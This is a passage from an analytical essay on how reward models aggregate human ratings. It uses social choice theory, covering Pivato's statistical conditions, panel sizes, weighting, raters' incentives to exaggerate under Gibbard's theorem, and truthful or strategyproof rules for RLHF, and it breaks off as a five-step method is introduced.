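For relative utilitarianism with accurate scores, the number of people required falls to 8 × (variance of intensities) / (p × δ²). With a variance of 1, coming within 0.05 of the optimum (δ = 0.05) with 95% probability (p = 0.05) would take 64,000 people. These figures are pessimistic because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold for every possible distribution. If the average error follows a bell curve and there are only two alternatives, about 1,100 people would be enough. The general requirement could also be too low, because its proof applies a bound for one fixed alternative to whichever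 alternative wins, and the winner is likely to have had errors in its favour. Multiplying the general requirement by m/2, where m is the number of alternatives, safely allows for this.

The critical assumption is that everyone has the same expected intensity. Pivato remarks that this involves no loss of generality, because a planner could incorporate any differences in expected intensity into the utilities. That is true only if the planner knows the differences, because the planner averages the utilities they observe. In the example, anyone who ranks C first has a range of 10 and anyone who ranks A first has a range of 3, so a person's preferences predict their intensity, but averaging the rescaled scores doesn't use this information.

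An intense minority breaks the assumption in this way. Suppose a minority, making up a share q of people, prefers one answer and everyone else prefers the other, each by their full range. The majority's answer gets the higher sum of rescaled scores, but the minority's answer has the higher total utility if the minority cares more than (1 − q)/q times as much as the rest. This threshold is nine times for a minority of 10% and one and a half times for a minority of 40%. For C against A in the example, the minority is 40% and cares 3.3 times as much.

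Independence between people can fail too. If a change in benefit rules suddenly gives everyone in one community a stake in an answer about housing, their intensities rise together. Sampling a thousand members of that community then gives the planner little more information about average intensity than sampling a few, so the errors don't cancel at the rate given by the theorem.

Pivato proves similar results for ballots that collect less information, but they need stronger assumptions. In approval voting, each person may approve any set of alternatives. The theorem requires the utilities of approved alternatives to come from one distribution and those of the rest to come from another with a lower mean. Both distributions must be the same for everybody. When the alternatives are answers, this means that each answer must have the same average utility among the people who approve it. If everyone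 finds one answer barely acceptable and another superb, everyone approves both and the theorem doesn't apply.

When the raters in the example approve every answer that beats their own average, B wins with five approvals. If the developer somehow learned the two ranges and weighted each approval by 3 or 10, the totals would be 9 for A, 29 for B and 20 for C, so B would still win. Type Y raters approve both B and C, even though they value C at 10 and B at 6, and the weighting doesn't recover that difference. Correcting for intensity would fix the score totals here but not the approval totals.

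For rankings, the 2013 paper assumes that people's utilities come from one common distribution, sorted to match each person's preference order. It explicitly rules out people with some preference orders having systematically stronger preferences than people with others. With three alternatives, a symmetric distribution and a large population, the Borda count then almost certainly picks an alternative with nearly the highest average utility. This gives some support to reward models trained on comparisons, which rank answers by Borda count. But with seven alternatives and a normal distribution, the best points to award, on a scale from 1 to −1, are 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.56 and −1. The Borda count's even spacing (1, 0.67, 0.33 and so on) makes the gap between first and second place too small.

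In a companion paper, *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, Pivato (2014) points out that a majority prefers the first of two answers if the median of people's utility differences is positive, while that answer has the higher total utility if the mean is positive. Majorities therefore maximise total utility exactly when the mean and median have the same sign. For C against A, the differences are −3, −3, −3, 10 and 10, with a median of −3 and a mean of 2.2, so the majority prefers A even though C has the higher total utility. The mean and median are never more than one standard deviation apart, so a majority is sure to be right if the mean difference exceeds the standard deviation, but here the standard deviation is 6.4 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

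If utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution, the difference in utility between any two alternatives has the same mean and median. In a large enough population, the majority will then almost certainly prefer the alternative with the higher total utility in every pair. With illustrative constants, Pivato puts the probability at 97.5% or more for ten thousand voters and seven alternatives. But a small group with a lot at stake skews the distribution, and the normal model excludes that case by assumption.

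Pivato concludes in the 2013 paper that utilitarian choice is fairly easy to achieve if the population meets the statistical conditions, and leaves whether real populations meet them to empirical research. In reward modelling, whether the conditions hold probably varies by prompt. How strongly people care may be nearly unrelated to which option they prefer when they choose between two jokes, but this is much less likely when they choose between two answers about disability benefits, because people who claim the benefits care more than others do and want different things.

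### How many raters a panel needs

Most developers collect a handful of ratings per answer, a long way from the populations in these theorems. After Raj's PEBS method had corrected each rater's use of the scale, its predictions still missed individual PRISM scores by about 23 points out of 100. Part of that is the reward model's own error, so 23 is a slightly high estimate of how far one person's score typically lies from an answer's mean. The standard error of a mean of n independent ratings would then be 23/√n:

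| Ratings per answer | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10.3 points |
| 20 | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 1.0 point |

If two answers go to separate panels of five, the standard error of the difference between their means is 14.5 points, so any gap below about 29 could easily be chance. Having the same five people score both answers helps, because each person's offset cancels. The error grows when the highest-scoring answer is picked from many. Among ten equally good answers with five ratings each, the highest mean is on average about 16 points too high.

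A reward model can average out much of the noise in each answer's five ratings by learning from thousands of similar answers, but it can't average out the bias from a covariance that recurs in all of them. A developer can therefore limit the effect of noise by spreading a fixed budget over many answers, but addressing bias requires different information about the raters.

Combining raters' scores more cleverly can also reduce the number of raters needed. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowdworkers from Thailand each use an 11-point scale to answer the same 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives at holidays. They then used the answers of up to 20 people to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19.

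They compared regularised averaging with a small neural network. Regularised averaging takes the share of the panel that gave each score and pulls it towards the typical distribution over all questions, which reduces the effect of chance in small panels. The network is trained on questions where the second group's answers are known. Its input includes who gave which score, so it can learn that one person is harsh and that another tends to agree with the majority.

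The network's advantage grew with the number of grades on the scale. To match regularised averaging with 18 people, it needed about 17 people when answers were binary and about 10 on a five-point scale. Over the range of panel sizes, it needed about 44% fewer people on five-point scales and 54% fewer on 11-point scales.

Kagrecha and colleagues attribute the pattern to the information that averaging discards. To estimate the share of people who score an item 2 or lower, averaging uses only whether each panel member's score is 2 or lower. It ignores how far below 2 a score lies and whether the person who gave it always scores low. With a yes-or-no question, there is nothing further to use. This gives developers a reason to prefer scores to thumbs-up marks beyond the extra precision of each reply. However, the binary and five-point data came from merging grades on the 11-point scale, and people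 given a thumbs-up button might have answered differently.

The savings shrink when the ratings needed to train the network are counted. In the paper's hypothetical example, 10,000 items each receive 20 five-point ratings, for a total of 200,000. In a test closer to how developers train reward models, the network needed 29% fewer people, so 14 ratings per item would be enough. That makes 140,000 ratings, plus 20,000 to train the network on 1,000 of the items, a saving of 20%. The calculation assumes that the same people rate every item. If most raters see only a few items, the researchers expect that a network would also need information about the items and the raters.

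A developer who wants only a mean score may gain less from the network. The argument about discarded information concerns the share of people at or below each grade, whereas an ordinary mean already uses the exact value of every score. The network could still improve the mean by adjusting for harsh raters, but a simple offset for each rater could also do this.

The network is also trained to predict other people's ratings, not their welfare. If the population's mean score favours B because of the covariance, a better aggregator will pick B from fewer raters' scores.

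### Why the target is a weighted sum

So far the comparison has been with total utility, and a reader might ask why anyone should add utilities at all when people want different things. For a developer who must serve everybody with one model, part of the answer lies in how training works. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose that each person i would like the model that does best on their own reward r(i), less this penalty, and that the developer gives person i a weight w(i), with weights adding to 1. The weighted average of everyone's objectives is

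Σ w(i) × (expected r(i) − penalty) = expected value of Σ w(i) × r(i) − penalty.

The right side is an ordinary training objective with a single reward, the weighted sum. Once the developer has that sum for every answer, knowing who likes what can't improve the average result. Knowing the median utility of every answer isn't enough to get the best average result. In the example, the medians are 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so a developer who trained on them would favour A, which has the lowest total.

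Weighted sums of utility are also connected to efficiency. If a model can give different answers with different probabilities, its possible pairs of expected utilities for type X and type Y raters fill a triangle with corners at (3, 0) for A, (2, 6) for B and (0, 10) for C. The efficient models, which can't be changed to help one type without hurting the other, lie on the outer edge from A through B to C. Each of them maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, so any dispute over which efficient model to choose is entirely about the weights. Aouad and colleagues weight everyone equally, so their target is the population average.

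Not everybody will accept weights fixed in advance. A sum treats 10 units for one person and none for another as equal to 5 units each. Someone who wanted to raise the lower of the two types' expected utilities would give A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7, so that every rater has an expected utility of about 2.6. This mixture also maximises a weighted sum in which type X utilities count four times as much as the other type's, but finding that weight requires knowing the utilities. The right weight would be different on another prompt, so a developer with this aim can't use one set of weights for every prompt.

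### Whose utilities enter the sum

Even if the raters' utilities are measured perfectly, the raters may not resemble the users. In the example, two of the five raters (40%) are of type Y. If only 30% of users are of type Y, mean utility among users is 2.1 for A, 3.2 for B and 3.0 for C. The raters' total is highest for C, but users would be better off on average with B.

Survey researchers deal with this by weighting. Each type Y rater counts as 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 of a person and each type X rater as 0.7/0.6 = 1.17, which restores the users' averages exactly. Weighting also adds noise. The effective number of raters is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which here is 4.8 out of 5. But if a group supplies 5% of the raters and 30% of the users, each of its raters needs a weight of 6, and a panel of 100 becomes as noisy as an evenly weighted panel of 43.

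Weighting also requires the developer to know which group each rater belongs to, and types X and Y are defined by preference. Age, education and politics may be poor substitutes for preference. Such traits explained very little of the variation in the PluriHarms scores, so matching raters to users on them could leave most of the difference between raters and users uncorrected. Learned aggregation doesn't avoid the problem. Kagrecha and colleagues' network learns to predict the rest of the same pool, so it reproduces whatever is unusual about that pool.

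A rater's influence also depends on how many ratings they submit. Suppose the developer pools ratings over many prompts like the one in the example, and each type X rater submits three times as many as each type Y rater. Type X then supplies nine of every eleven ratings. Even if all scores equal true utilities, the pooled means are about 2.5 for A, 2.7 for B and 1.8 for C, and C falls from first place to last. Weighting each rating by the inverse of the number its rater submitted would give every person equal influence again, though a person who rated only three answers would add a lot of noise.

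Equal weight per person isn't obviously the right goal for a chatbot. The utility one person gets from a thousand answers a month may matter more than the utility another gets from two. If the aim is average utility per answer, heavy users should count for more. Thumbs-up counts would reflect usage correctly only if everyone rated the same fraction of their answers, but some people never click.

Unequal participation would correct the distortion caused by rescaling if people's chances of leaving a rating were proportional to their ranges. A type Y rater would then leave ten ratings for every three from a type X rater. Pooling the rescaled scores would weight type Y to type X at 10 to 3, so the totals would be proportional to the true total utilities of 9, 18 and 20. People with more at stake plausibly rate more often, but so do people with more free time, and paid annotators rate whatever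 they are assigned.

If the developer has independent evidence about stakes, it makes sense to use it openly. Pivato cites a result by Azrieli and Kim for choices between two options, where people's utilities are independent but some people can be expected to care more. Among rules that give nobody a reason to lie, a majority vote weighted by each person's expected utility produces the highest expected total utility. A developer might likewise give claimants' ratings more weight for answers about benefits. This reduces the covariance that rescaling leaves behind, but somebody has to decide in advance how much more the claimants have at stake.

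## How raters gain by misreporting

A rater who cares which answer wins can often get a result they prefer by misreporting their view. On a score ballot, this usually means exaggerating their scores.

### Exaggeration in the example

With scores rescaled to 0–1, honest ratings total 3 for A, 3.2 for B and 2 for C, so B wins. Each type X rater likes A best and gives B 2/3. If one of them lowers B to 0, B's total falls to 2.53 and A wins. A is worth 3 units of utility to that rater and B is worth 2, so the rater gains one unit, while each type Y rater loses six. Any score for B below 0.47 from that rater would have the same effect.

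If both type Y raters respond by raising B from 0.6 to 1, B returns to 3.33 and wins. They are then falsely rating B as highly as C to avoid A, which is worth nothing to them. But if a second type X rater also lowers B to 0, B drops to 2.67 and the type Y raters cannot raise it further. If all three type X raters exaggerate, A wins however the type Y raters score B, and total utility falls from 18 to 9.

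Rescaling does stop raters from gaining by stretching their whole ballot, because it stretches everybody's. Without rescaling, suppose ballots run from 0 to 10 and the honest totals for A, B and C are 9, 18 and 20. A single type X rater could write 10, 5 and 0 instead of 3, 2 and 0, and B would then beat C by 21 to 20. Even with rescaling, raters can still misreport their scores for the answers between their best and worst.

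Misreporting can raise total utility. With honest pairwise comparisons, A wins the Borda count with 6 points. If both type Y raters claim to prefer B to C, B wins with 7 points, and total utility rises from 9 to 18.

### Gibbard's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so it does not cover score ballots. Campaigners for score voting sometimes present them as a way around the impossibility results, as in the web page *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*.

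Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem shows that that route cannot guarantee honest reports. The theorem applies to any procedure in which each person chooses a report from a finite list and the reports determine one outcome without chance. The reports can be rankings, ticks, scores or prices. If at least three outcomes are possible and no one person can dictate the result, the procedure is not strategyproof, meaning that at least one person could have preferences for which no single report is best whatever the others do.

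In the example, the rescaled scores from everyone except one type X rater add up to 2 for A, 2.53 for B and 2 for C. That rater can make A win only by giving B less than 0.47. If a type Y rater replaces one of the other type X raters, the totals become 1 for A, 2.47 for B and 3 for C. A can no longer win, and B beats C only if the rater gives B more than 0.53. No single score for B gets the rater the best available result in both cases. A rater who wrongly expects the first case and gives B a 0 makes C, their least favourite answer, win.

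When there are only two answers, a rater always does best by giving the preferred one the top score and the other the bottom score, so a single comparison on its own is strategyproof. A reward model, however, fits one set of rewards to comparisons among many answers, which is why the type Y raters could gain by lying about B and C. Some randomized methods are strategyproof, but they yield lower total utility.

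### Why large groups push scores to the ends

Gibbard's theorem doesn't say what form the lies will take. Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, work this out for large electorates, where a ballot matters only if two candidates are nearly tied for first place. Let p(AB) be the chance of a near-tie between A and B, and let s and u be a rater's scores and utilities. The chance that the ballot changes the winner is proportional to the gap between the two scores, so the expected gain from voting is

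p(AB) × (s(A) − s(B)) × (u(A) − u(B)),

plus the same expression for A and C and for B and C. For a type X rater, the part that depends on B's score is

s(B) × (2 × p(BC) − p(AB)).

Each extra point for B changes the rater's expected utility by the same amount, so the honest score of 2/3 is never better than both the lowest and the highest score. The rater should give B the lowest score if a near-tie between A and B is more than twice as likely as one between B and C, and the highest if it is less than twice as likely.

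Nuñez and Laslier call a ballot extremal if it distinguishes between candidates and isn't an average of other available ballots. For three answers scored from 0 to 10, the six extremal ballots are the approval ballots multiplied by ten. They prove that score voting and approval voting are therefore strategically equivalent in large electorates, meaning that the two systems have matching equilibria (situations in which nobody gains by changing their own ballot) with the same likely winners. In equilibrium, a voter gives a middle score only if they are indifferent between raising and lowering it. If raters are strategic, a developer who replaces a thumbs-up button with an 11-point scale learns nothing more about strength of preference.

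Extreme scores can even contradict the rater's own order of preference. The blog post *range voting harmful* (2024) describes a voter who prefers p to q, q to r and r to s, and who is almost certain that the top two will be either p and q or r and s. The voter's best ballot gives 1 to p and r and 0 to q and s. Anyone reading that ballot would wrongly conclude that the voter prefers r to q.

Strategic approvals can still contain some information about utility. The formula above tells a type X rater to approve B if its rescaled utility, 2/3, exceeds

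p(AB) / (p(AB) + p(BC)).

This threshold depends on the rater's beliefs about the likely result. For type Y raters, who like C best, p(BC) replaces p(AB) in the numerator. If beliefs varied enough to spread each type's thresholds evenly between 0 and 1, the expected approvals would be 3, 3.2 and 2, as with random thresholds. But raters who have seen the same earlier results will probably hold similar beliefs, so their thresholds will cluster.

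Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, derives the beliefs from a model in which each vote has a small chance of going unrecorded. With many voters, any candidate's most likely near-tie is with the expected winner, and the expected winner's is with the runner-up. The best strategy is then simple:

- Approve everyone you prefer to the expected winner, and nobody you like less.
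- Approve the expected winner only if you prefer them to the expected runner-up.

Voters who follow this rule never approve one candidate while leaving out another they like better. The strange ballot in *range voting harmful* requires two separate races to be likely at once, which Laslier's model rules out.

Suppose the raters expect B to come first and A second. Type X raters approve only A. Type Y raters approve C and also B, because they prefer B to A. A wins with 3 approvals, while B and C get 2 each. If the raters had instead approved everything above their own average, B would have won with 5 approvals, ahead of A with 3 and C with 2. Once everyone expects A to win, no rater has a reason to change their approvals.

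In Laslier's equilibria, a losing candidate's approval rate equals the share of voters who prefer that candidate to the winner. The totals record majorities and contain nothing about how strongly anyone feels. Laslier proves that a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote, wins the only equilibrium if one exists and has a single strongest rival. In the example, A beats both B and C by three to two, although it has the lowest total utility. (B and C tie as A's strongest rival, so the uniqueness result doesn't strictly apply.)

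These predictions about winners are less secure than the argument for extreme scores. Durand, Macé and Núñez, in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, study approval voting among three candidates when the number of voters is random. They find that every stable equilibrium violates the ordering conditions, which are the restrictions on beliefs about near-ties that earlier results relied on. In some of these equilibria, the strength of voters' preferences affects how they vote. These findings don't weaken the argument for extreme scores, because it assumes only that every extra point is worth the same.

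Reward modelling gives raters a reason to exaggerate even without a near-tie. In the idealised case where training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(β × reward), a higher mean score for B makes the model produce B more often and everything else less often. A rater benefits from this if they value B more than what the model would otherwise produce on average, so given everyone else's scores, their best score for any one answer is always at one end of the scale.

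Which end of the scale a rater should choose for B can depend on β. Suppose the mean rescaled scores for A, B and C are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.40, and the original model produces the three answers equally often. At β = 10, the model's answers other than B have an average utility of 2.64 for a type X rater. B's utility is 2, so the rater should push B down. At β = 1, the average for the other answers is only 1.65, so the rater should push B up. Raters would rarely know β, so even those who want to exaggerate may not know which way to do it.

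### When a middle score is best

When the panel is small, a rater can gain by giving an answer a middle score. Suppose answer P is worth $1,000 to a rater, Q is worth nothing and R costs them $1,000. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and the rater knows that the other raters' totals for P, Q and R are equally likely to be (92, 93, 90) or (88, 92, 99).

| Rater's scores for P, Q and R | Others total 92, 93, 90 | Others total 88, 92, 99 | Average payoff |
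|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | P wins: $1,000 | R wins: −$1,000 | $0 |
| 10, 10, 0 | Q wins: $0 | Q wins: $0 | $0 |
| 10, 8, 0 | P wins: $1,000 | Q wins: $0 | $500 |

If a rater gives P 10 points and R 0, Q must get an 8, because it needs more than 7 points to overtake R and fewer than 9 to stay behind P. The 8 is still a misreport, because Q's value is halfway between P's and R's. The honest scores of 10, 5 and 0 would gain the rater nothing on average.

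The middle score works because ten points are a lot compared with the gaps between the totals, and because the rater knows those totals precisely. If many totals were possible, each extra point would have about the same chance of mattering, and the best score would again be at one end of the scale. Nuñez and Laslier give their own example with seven voters and grades of 0, 1 and 2, in which two voters do best by giving their second choice a 1 because they cannot predict how another voter will behave. *Overstating*, an earlier version of the paper, adds that even in small electorates extra grades do not significantly change which candidates can win.

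Even on a panel as small as five, raters seldom see each other's scores, so few could work out that giving an 8 would serve them better than giving a 10. Those who exaggerate will probably choose scores at the ends of the scale.

### What simulations show

Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for score voting, used simulations to estimate how much harm strategic voting does on average. The simulated voters have known utilities and vote either honestly or strategically. Bayesian regret is the average amount by which the winner's utility falls short of the best candidate's. Shentrup's *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index* converts regret to a percentage, where 100% means the best candidate always wins and 0% means the winners are no better than candidates picked at random.

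Each simulated election has five candidates. In one set of four million elections, 20 voters have random utilities. In another set of about 2.2 million, 50 voters have utilities based on two political issues. The figures below for strategic plurality voting are regrets from *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals*, converted to the same percentage.

| Method | Voters | Random utilities | Two issues |
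|---|---|---|---|
| Score voting | Honest | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Approval voting | Honest | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Score or approval voting | Strategic | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Borda count | Honest | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Borda count | Strategic | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| Plurality (one vote each) | Honest | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| Plurality (one vote each) | Strategic | 39.1% | 39.2% |

With random utilities, strategic voting raises score voting's loss from 3.3% to 21%. It hurts the Borda count much more, which should worry developers who train on comparisons. Score voting did better than every other practical method in all 144 of Smith's simulations, according to a passage from William Poundstone's book quoted in *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically*. Every method did better with honest voters.

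These percentages depend heavily on how the simulation generates utilities. Rescaled totals are reliable when the people who prefer one candidate care no more on average than those who prefer another, as happens when utilities are random. The example with five raters does not meet this condition. Choosing at random among its three answers gives an average total utility of 15.7 and the best answer gives 20, so on Shentrup's scale B scores 54% and A scores −154%. Exaggeration would therefore turn a mediocre result into one far worse than picking at random.

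These figures also depend on what the simulated strategic voters believe. With random utilities, a majority vote between two candidates picked at random from five would score about 39%, almost the same as strategic plurality. This suggests that the simulated voters treat two candidates as front-runners regardless of how good they are, whereas real polls would usually favour better candidates. If strategic voters were as well informed as those in Laslier's model, they would elect the Condorcet winner where one exists, and the honest Condorcet method in Shentrup's table scores about 85%. The 79% for strategic score voting may therefore be too low for such voters.

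Jameson Quinn built a simulator with more elaborate assumptions. According to the Center for Election Science, it separately models how voters feel, what they learn from the media about who is likely to win, and how they combine the two when they vote. The simulator's measure, voter satisfaction efficiency, uses the same scale from random to perfect. In his discussion thread *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, Kearns (2017) asked why a Condorcet method had done extremely well in Quinn's simulation when Smith's results were so different. Quinn replied that his simulation generated a more realistic range of elections.

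Quinn has also warned against taking some of his own strategic results literally. In *Simplified VSE graph* (2017), he says his strategy for instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidates one at a time, assumes that nobody else is using it. If everyone uses it, it can elect the least popular of the candidates capable of beating whoever would have won under honest voting. He doubts that normal people would think of the strategy. In 2023, Wolk, Quinn and Marcus Ogren added a measure of how much voters stand to gain from strategy, and recommended following score voting with an automatic runoff.

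Voters may also differ in how strategic they are. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)* considers an election where one candidate's supporters exaggerate more than the other's. It reports that score voting still had less regret than instant-runoff and Condorcet methods, even in simulations designed to make the problem severe. This helps in choosing between voting methods, but doesn't show how much the more strategic side gains. In the example, B wins when everyone is honest, and still wins if only the type Y raters exaggerate by raising it. If only the type X raters exaggerate, they get A instead.

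### Which raters have a reason to misreport

Paid annotators usually have little reason to care which answer wins, since many will never use the finished model. They do care about finishing quickly and keeping their jobs, and a badly designed bonus can give them a reason to misreport. If a company pays raters for agreeing with the majority, type Y raters who realise that most of their colleagues are type X have an incentive to copy the type X scores. The totals would then be 5 for A, 3.33 for B and 0 for C, and the data would no longer show the minority's preferences, even though nobody was trying to influence the model.

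Ordinary users do care about the model, but each supplies a tiny share of the ratings for a model that millions of people use, so working out a strategic rating probably isn't worth their time. They may still click thumbs-down on a decent answer because they are annoyed. This can push scores to the ends of the scale, as strategic rating does, even though the user isn't trying to change the result.

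Organised groups have much more influence. With 1,000 raters in the same three-to-two mix, the honest totals are 600 for A, 640 for B and 400 for C. If 61 of the 600 type X raters agree to lower their ratings of B to 0, A wins. A also wins if a campaign recruits 41 outsiders to rate A 1 and the other answers 0.

People with a stake in a product have a motive to misreport even when they act alone. If a seller's ratings make a model a tenth of a percentage point more likely to recommend their software, the seller gains 1,000 extra recommendations over a million relevant conversations. The seller may honestly value that result very highly, but the value comes from their sales and has little to do with how good the answer is for the person who asked, so even a perfectly accurate measure of the seller's utility would be a poor guide for training.

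### Strategy and carelessness

Careless raters distort the order of the totals much less than strategic raters do, provided their errors are random. If 200 of the 1,000 raters, drawn evenly from both types, click at random, the mean scores move from 0.60, 0.64 and 0.40 to about 0.58, 0.61 and 0.42. The gaps shrink and B still wins, but 61 raters who exaggerate in the same direction are enough to change the winner. Carelessness becomes as harmful as strategy when raters share a shortcut, such as giving longer answers higher scores without reading them.

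Feedback data contains much better evidence of carelessness than of strategy. The PRISM rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 had no obvious strategic reason to score identical replies differently. The lasting differences that Raj found between harsh and generous raters could come from strategy, but honest raters with different standards would produce them too.

Many voters in the French voting experiments left the ends of the longer scale unused, which a strategic voter would never do. This gives some reason to doubt that people exaggerate automatically, but these voters had nothing to gain by exaggerating because their ballots had no effect on who became president.

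Extreme scores alone don't show that raters are exaggerating, because an honest rater may see answers as either good or bad. A developer could test for exaggeration by telling a random half of the raters that their scores will train a model they use, and truthfully telling the other half that theirs will not. If the first group gives fewer middle scores but is equally consistent on repeated items, its members are probably exaggerating. If they are also more consistent, they may be paying more attention.

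## Protecting the total from misreporting

Because exaggeration is hard to detect, a developer may prefer to ensure that raters gain nothing by it. Every known way of doing this has a drawback, usually that it ignores much of what raters report about how strongly they feel.

### Truthful voting rules

The simplest strategyproof method is a random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random and gives everybody that rater's favourite answer. A rater's ballot matters only if that rater is drawn, and then an honest ballot gets them the answer they want. In the example, A wins with probability 3/5, C wins with probability 2/5, and B, the compromise, never wins. The expected total utility is therefore 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4, compared with 20 if C always won.

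Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, looked for truthful rules with better guarantees. A rule is truthful if honesty always maximises a rater's expected utility. Three quarters of the time, their rule picks one of the m answers at random. Otherwise, it picks a rater at random and then picks at random from that rater's top √m answers, rounded down. In the worst case, it achieves at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4) of the highest possible total, measured in utilities rescaled to 0–1. With 100 answers, that guarantee is 1.2%, compared with 1% for simply picking an answer at random.

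A truthful rule can also use scores, with the random threshold described earlier. Draw a rater and a threshold T between 0 and 1. If the rater's score for their middle answer is above T, that answer wins. If not, their favourite wins with probability T and their least favourite otherwise. An honest score always gets the rater whichever of the two they prefer. These are the results in the example:

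| Method | Expected total utility (best possible: 20) | Expected rescaled total (best possible: 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rescaled scores, everyone honest | 18 | 3.2 |
| Sum of rescaled scores, all type X raters exaggerate | 9 | 3 |
| One random rater, random threshold | 16.5 | 2.97 |
| Any answer at random | 15.7 | 2.73 |
| Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's rule | 15.1 | 2.7 |
| Random dictatorship | 13.4 | 2.6 |

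All the truthful rules do much better than a sum of exaggerated scores on the shared utility scale, but slightly worse on the rescaled one. So whether a truthful rule is the better choice here depends on how much the two types care, which cannot be inferred from their ratings.

Scores also help in general. For three answers and many raters, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that no truthful rule based on rankings can guarantee more than 64.1% of the best rescaled total, while a rule that uses one random rater's scores guarantees over 66%. With two answers, a majority vote is truthful and always achieves the best total. When the number of answers, m, is large, they prove that truthful rules based on rankings, or on one random rater's ballot, cannot guarantee more than a fraction on the order of m^(−2/3). For truthful rules in general, they prove only that none can guarantee 94%. This leaves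 a wide gap, and they note that nobody has yet characterised the truthful rules that use scores.

To see where these powers of m come from, consider a rule that picks an answer at random half the time and otherwise picks from a random rater's top L answers. Let w be the best answer's average rescaled utility.

- Suppose at least half of that utility comes from raters who have the answer in their top L. At least a share w/2 of raters then do so, and drawing from a random rater's list finds the answer with probability at least w/(2L). A blind pick is worth at least 1/m on average, since every rater gives some answer a 1, so it keeps at least 1/(mw) of the best. These two shares multiply to 1/(2Lm), so the larger is at least 1/√(2Lm).
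- Otherwise, at least half comes from raters who like L other answers even more. Those other answers make a blind pick worth at least L/(2m) of the best.

Setting L = √m gives a guarantee of order m^(−3/4), and L = m^(1/3) gives m^(−2/3).

Lee's *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2013, revised 2019) claims the m^(−2/3) guarantee for a slightly different rule. The rule tosses a coin to choose between a random rater's favourite and a random pick from that rater's top m^(1/3) answers, and it never makes a blind pick. It doesn't achieve the claimed guarantee. For example, with about a million answers and ten million raters, one million raters might value answer P at almost 1 but each rank 100 others just above it, spread evenly over half of the answers. The other nine million each like only one answer, spread over the other half. P's total is a million,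 but the rule never picks it, and the answers it does pick have an expected total of 36. In general, this construction gives the rule an expected total of about 4m^(−5/6) of the best answer's, which shrinks faster than m^(−2/3). The proof has a wrong exponent near the end. Replacing the random favourite with a blind pick repairs the rule, by the argument above. Lee also claims that no truthful rule can do better, but the limit he cites covers only the restricted kinds of rule that Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen considered.

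Lee's more important point is that rescaling hides how much each rater cares. Suppose each of m answers is the favourite of a different rater, who has almost no interest in the others, but one rater cares enormously about the outcome and the rest hardly at all. The rescaled ballots are the same whichever rater cares. Some answer must win with probability at most 1/m, and its supporter could be the one who cares. So when utilities are on a shared scale, no rule that uses only rankings or rescaled scores can guarantee more than about 1/m of the highest possible total, which is what picking an answer at random guarantees.

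### One strategic rater in human-feedback training

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when raters misreport their comparisons to steer a trained model. They describe each answer by a list of features. Each rater gives each feature a weight, and the rater's utility for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. A strategic rater answers all comparisons as if their own weights were different.

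The method they attack, from Zhong and colleagues, estimates each rater's weights, adds them and picks the model with the highest cautious estimate of welfare. Suppose that four raters care only about detail, with a weight of 1/4 each, and a fifth cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. Answer P scores 0.9999 on detail. Answer Q scores 0.01 on humour and 0.99995 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. All other scores are 0. If everyone reports honestly, P's total is 0.9999 and Q's is 0.01. If the fifth rater pretends to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, Q's total rises to 0.99995 and Q wins. The fifth rater gains 0.01, and the other four get nothing. Lowering Q's humour score towards 0 brings the share of true welfare lost as close to 100% as one likes.

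This attack works because one rater can claim as much weight as the other four combined. Rescaling each rater's weights to the same overall size would stop it, since the four honest raters would then outweigh the fifth by four to one. Gibbard's theorem implies that rescaling wouldn't stop every attack.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use that theorem to prove that any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. The proof gives each answer its own feature, so raters can have any preferences. Each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof method that involves no chance and can produce at least three different answers must always follow one particular rater. Suppose that rater puts A first and B second, while everyone else puts B first and A last. The method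 picks A, for a total of about 1, although B would give almost k. With five raters, the method loses nearly 80% of the possible total. A method that can produce only two answers does even worse when everyone finds both nearly worthless.

The new bound is compatible with Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's results, although the two seem to conflict. With three answers and 1,000 raters, their best rules guarantee over 60% of the optimum, while the bound allows only 0.1%. Those rules choose partly at random, and the proof covers such rules only when there are far more answers than raters. The bound applies to rules without randomness even when there are very few answers.

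In that part of the proof, each rater has a different favourite and everybody has the same second choice, hidden among many similar answers. A random dictatorship never picks the shared second choice. The proof does not account for rules that pick from a random rater's top two. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that these rules are also truthful, and they would pick the shared choice half the time. But the bound still holds for rules based on rankings if the shared choice is further down. If each of five raters has 100 private favourites, all worth nearly 1, and the shared answer is in 101st place, a truthful rule that uses one rater's ranking cannot favour a lower-ranked answer over a higher one. It therefore picks the shared answer with probability at most 1/101 and keeps about 21% of the best total. With the 501 answers this requires, the rule of Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen guarantees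 only 0.35%, so the two results are consistent.

### The median method

To get around the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method has five steps:

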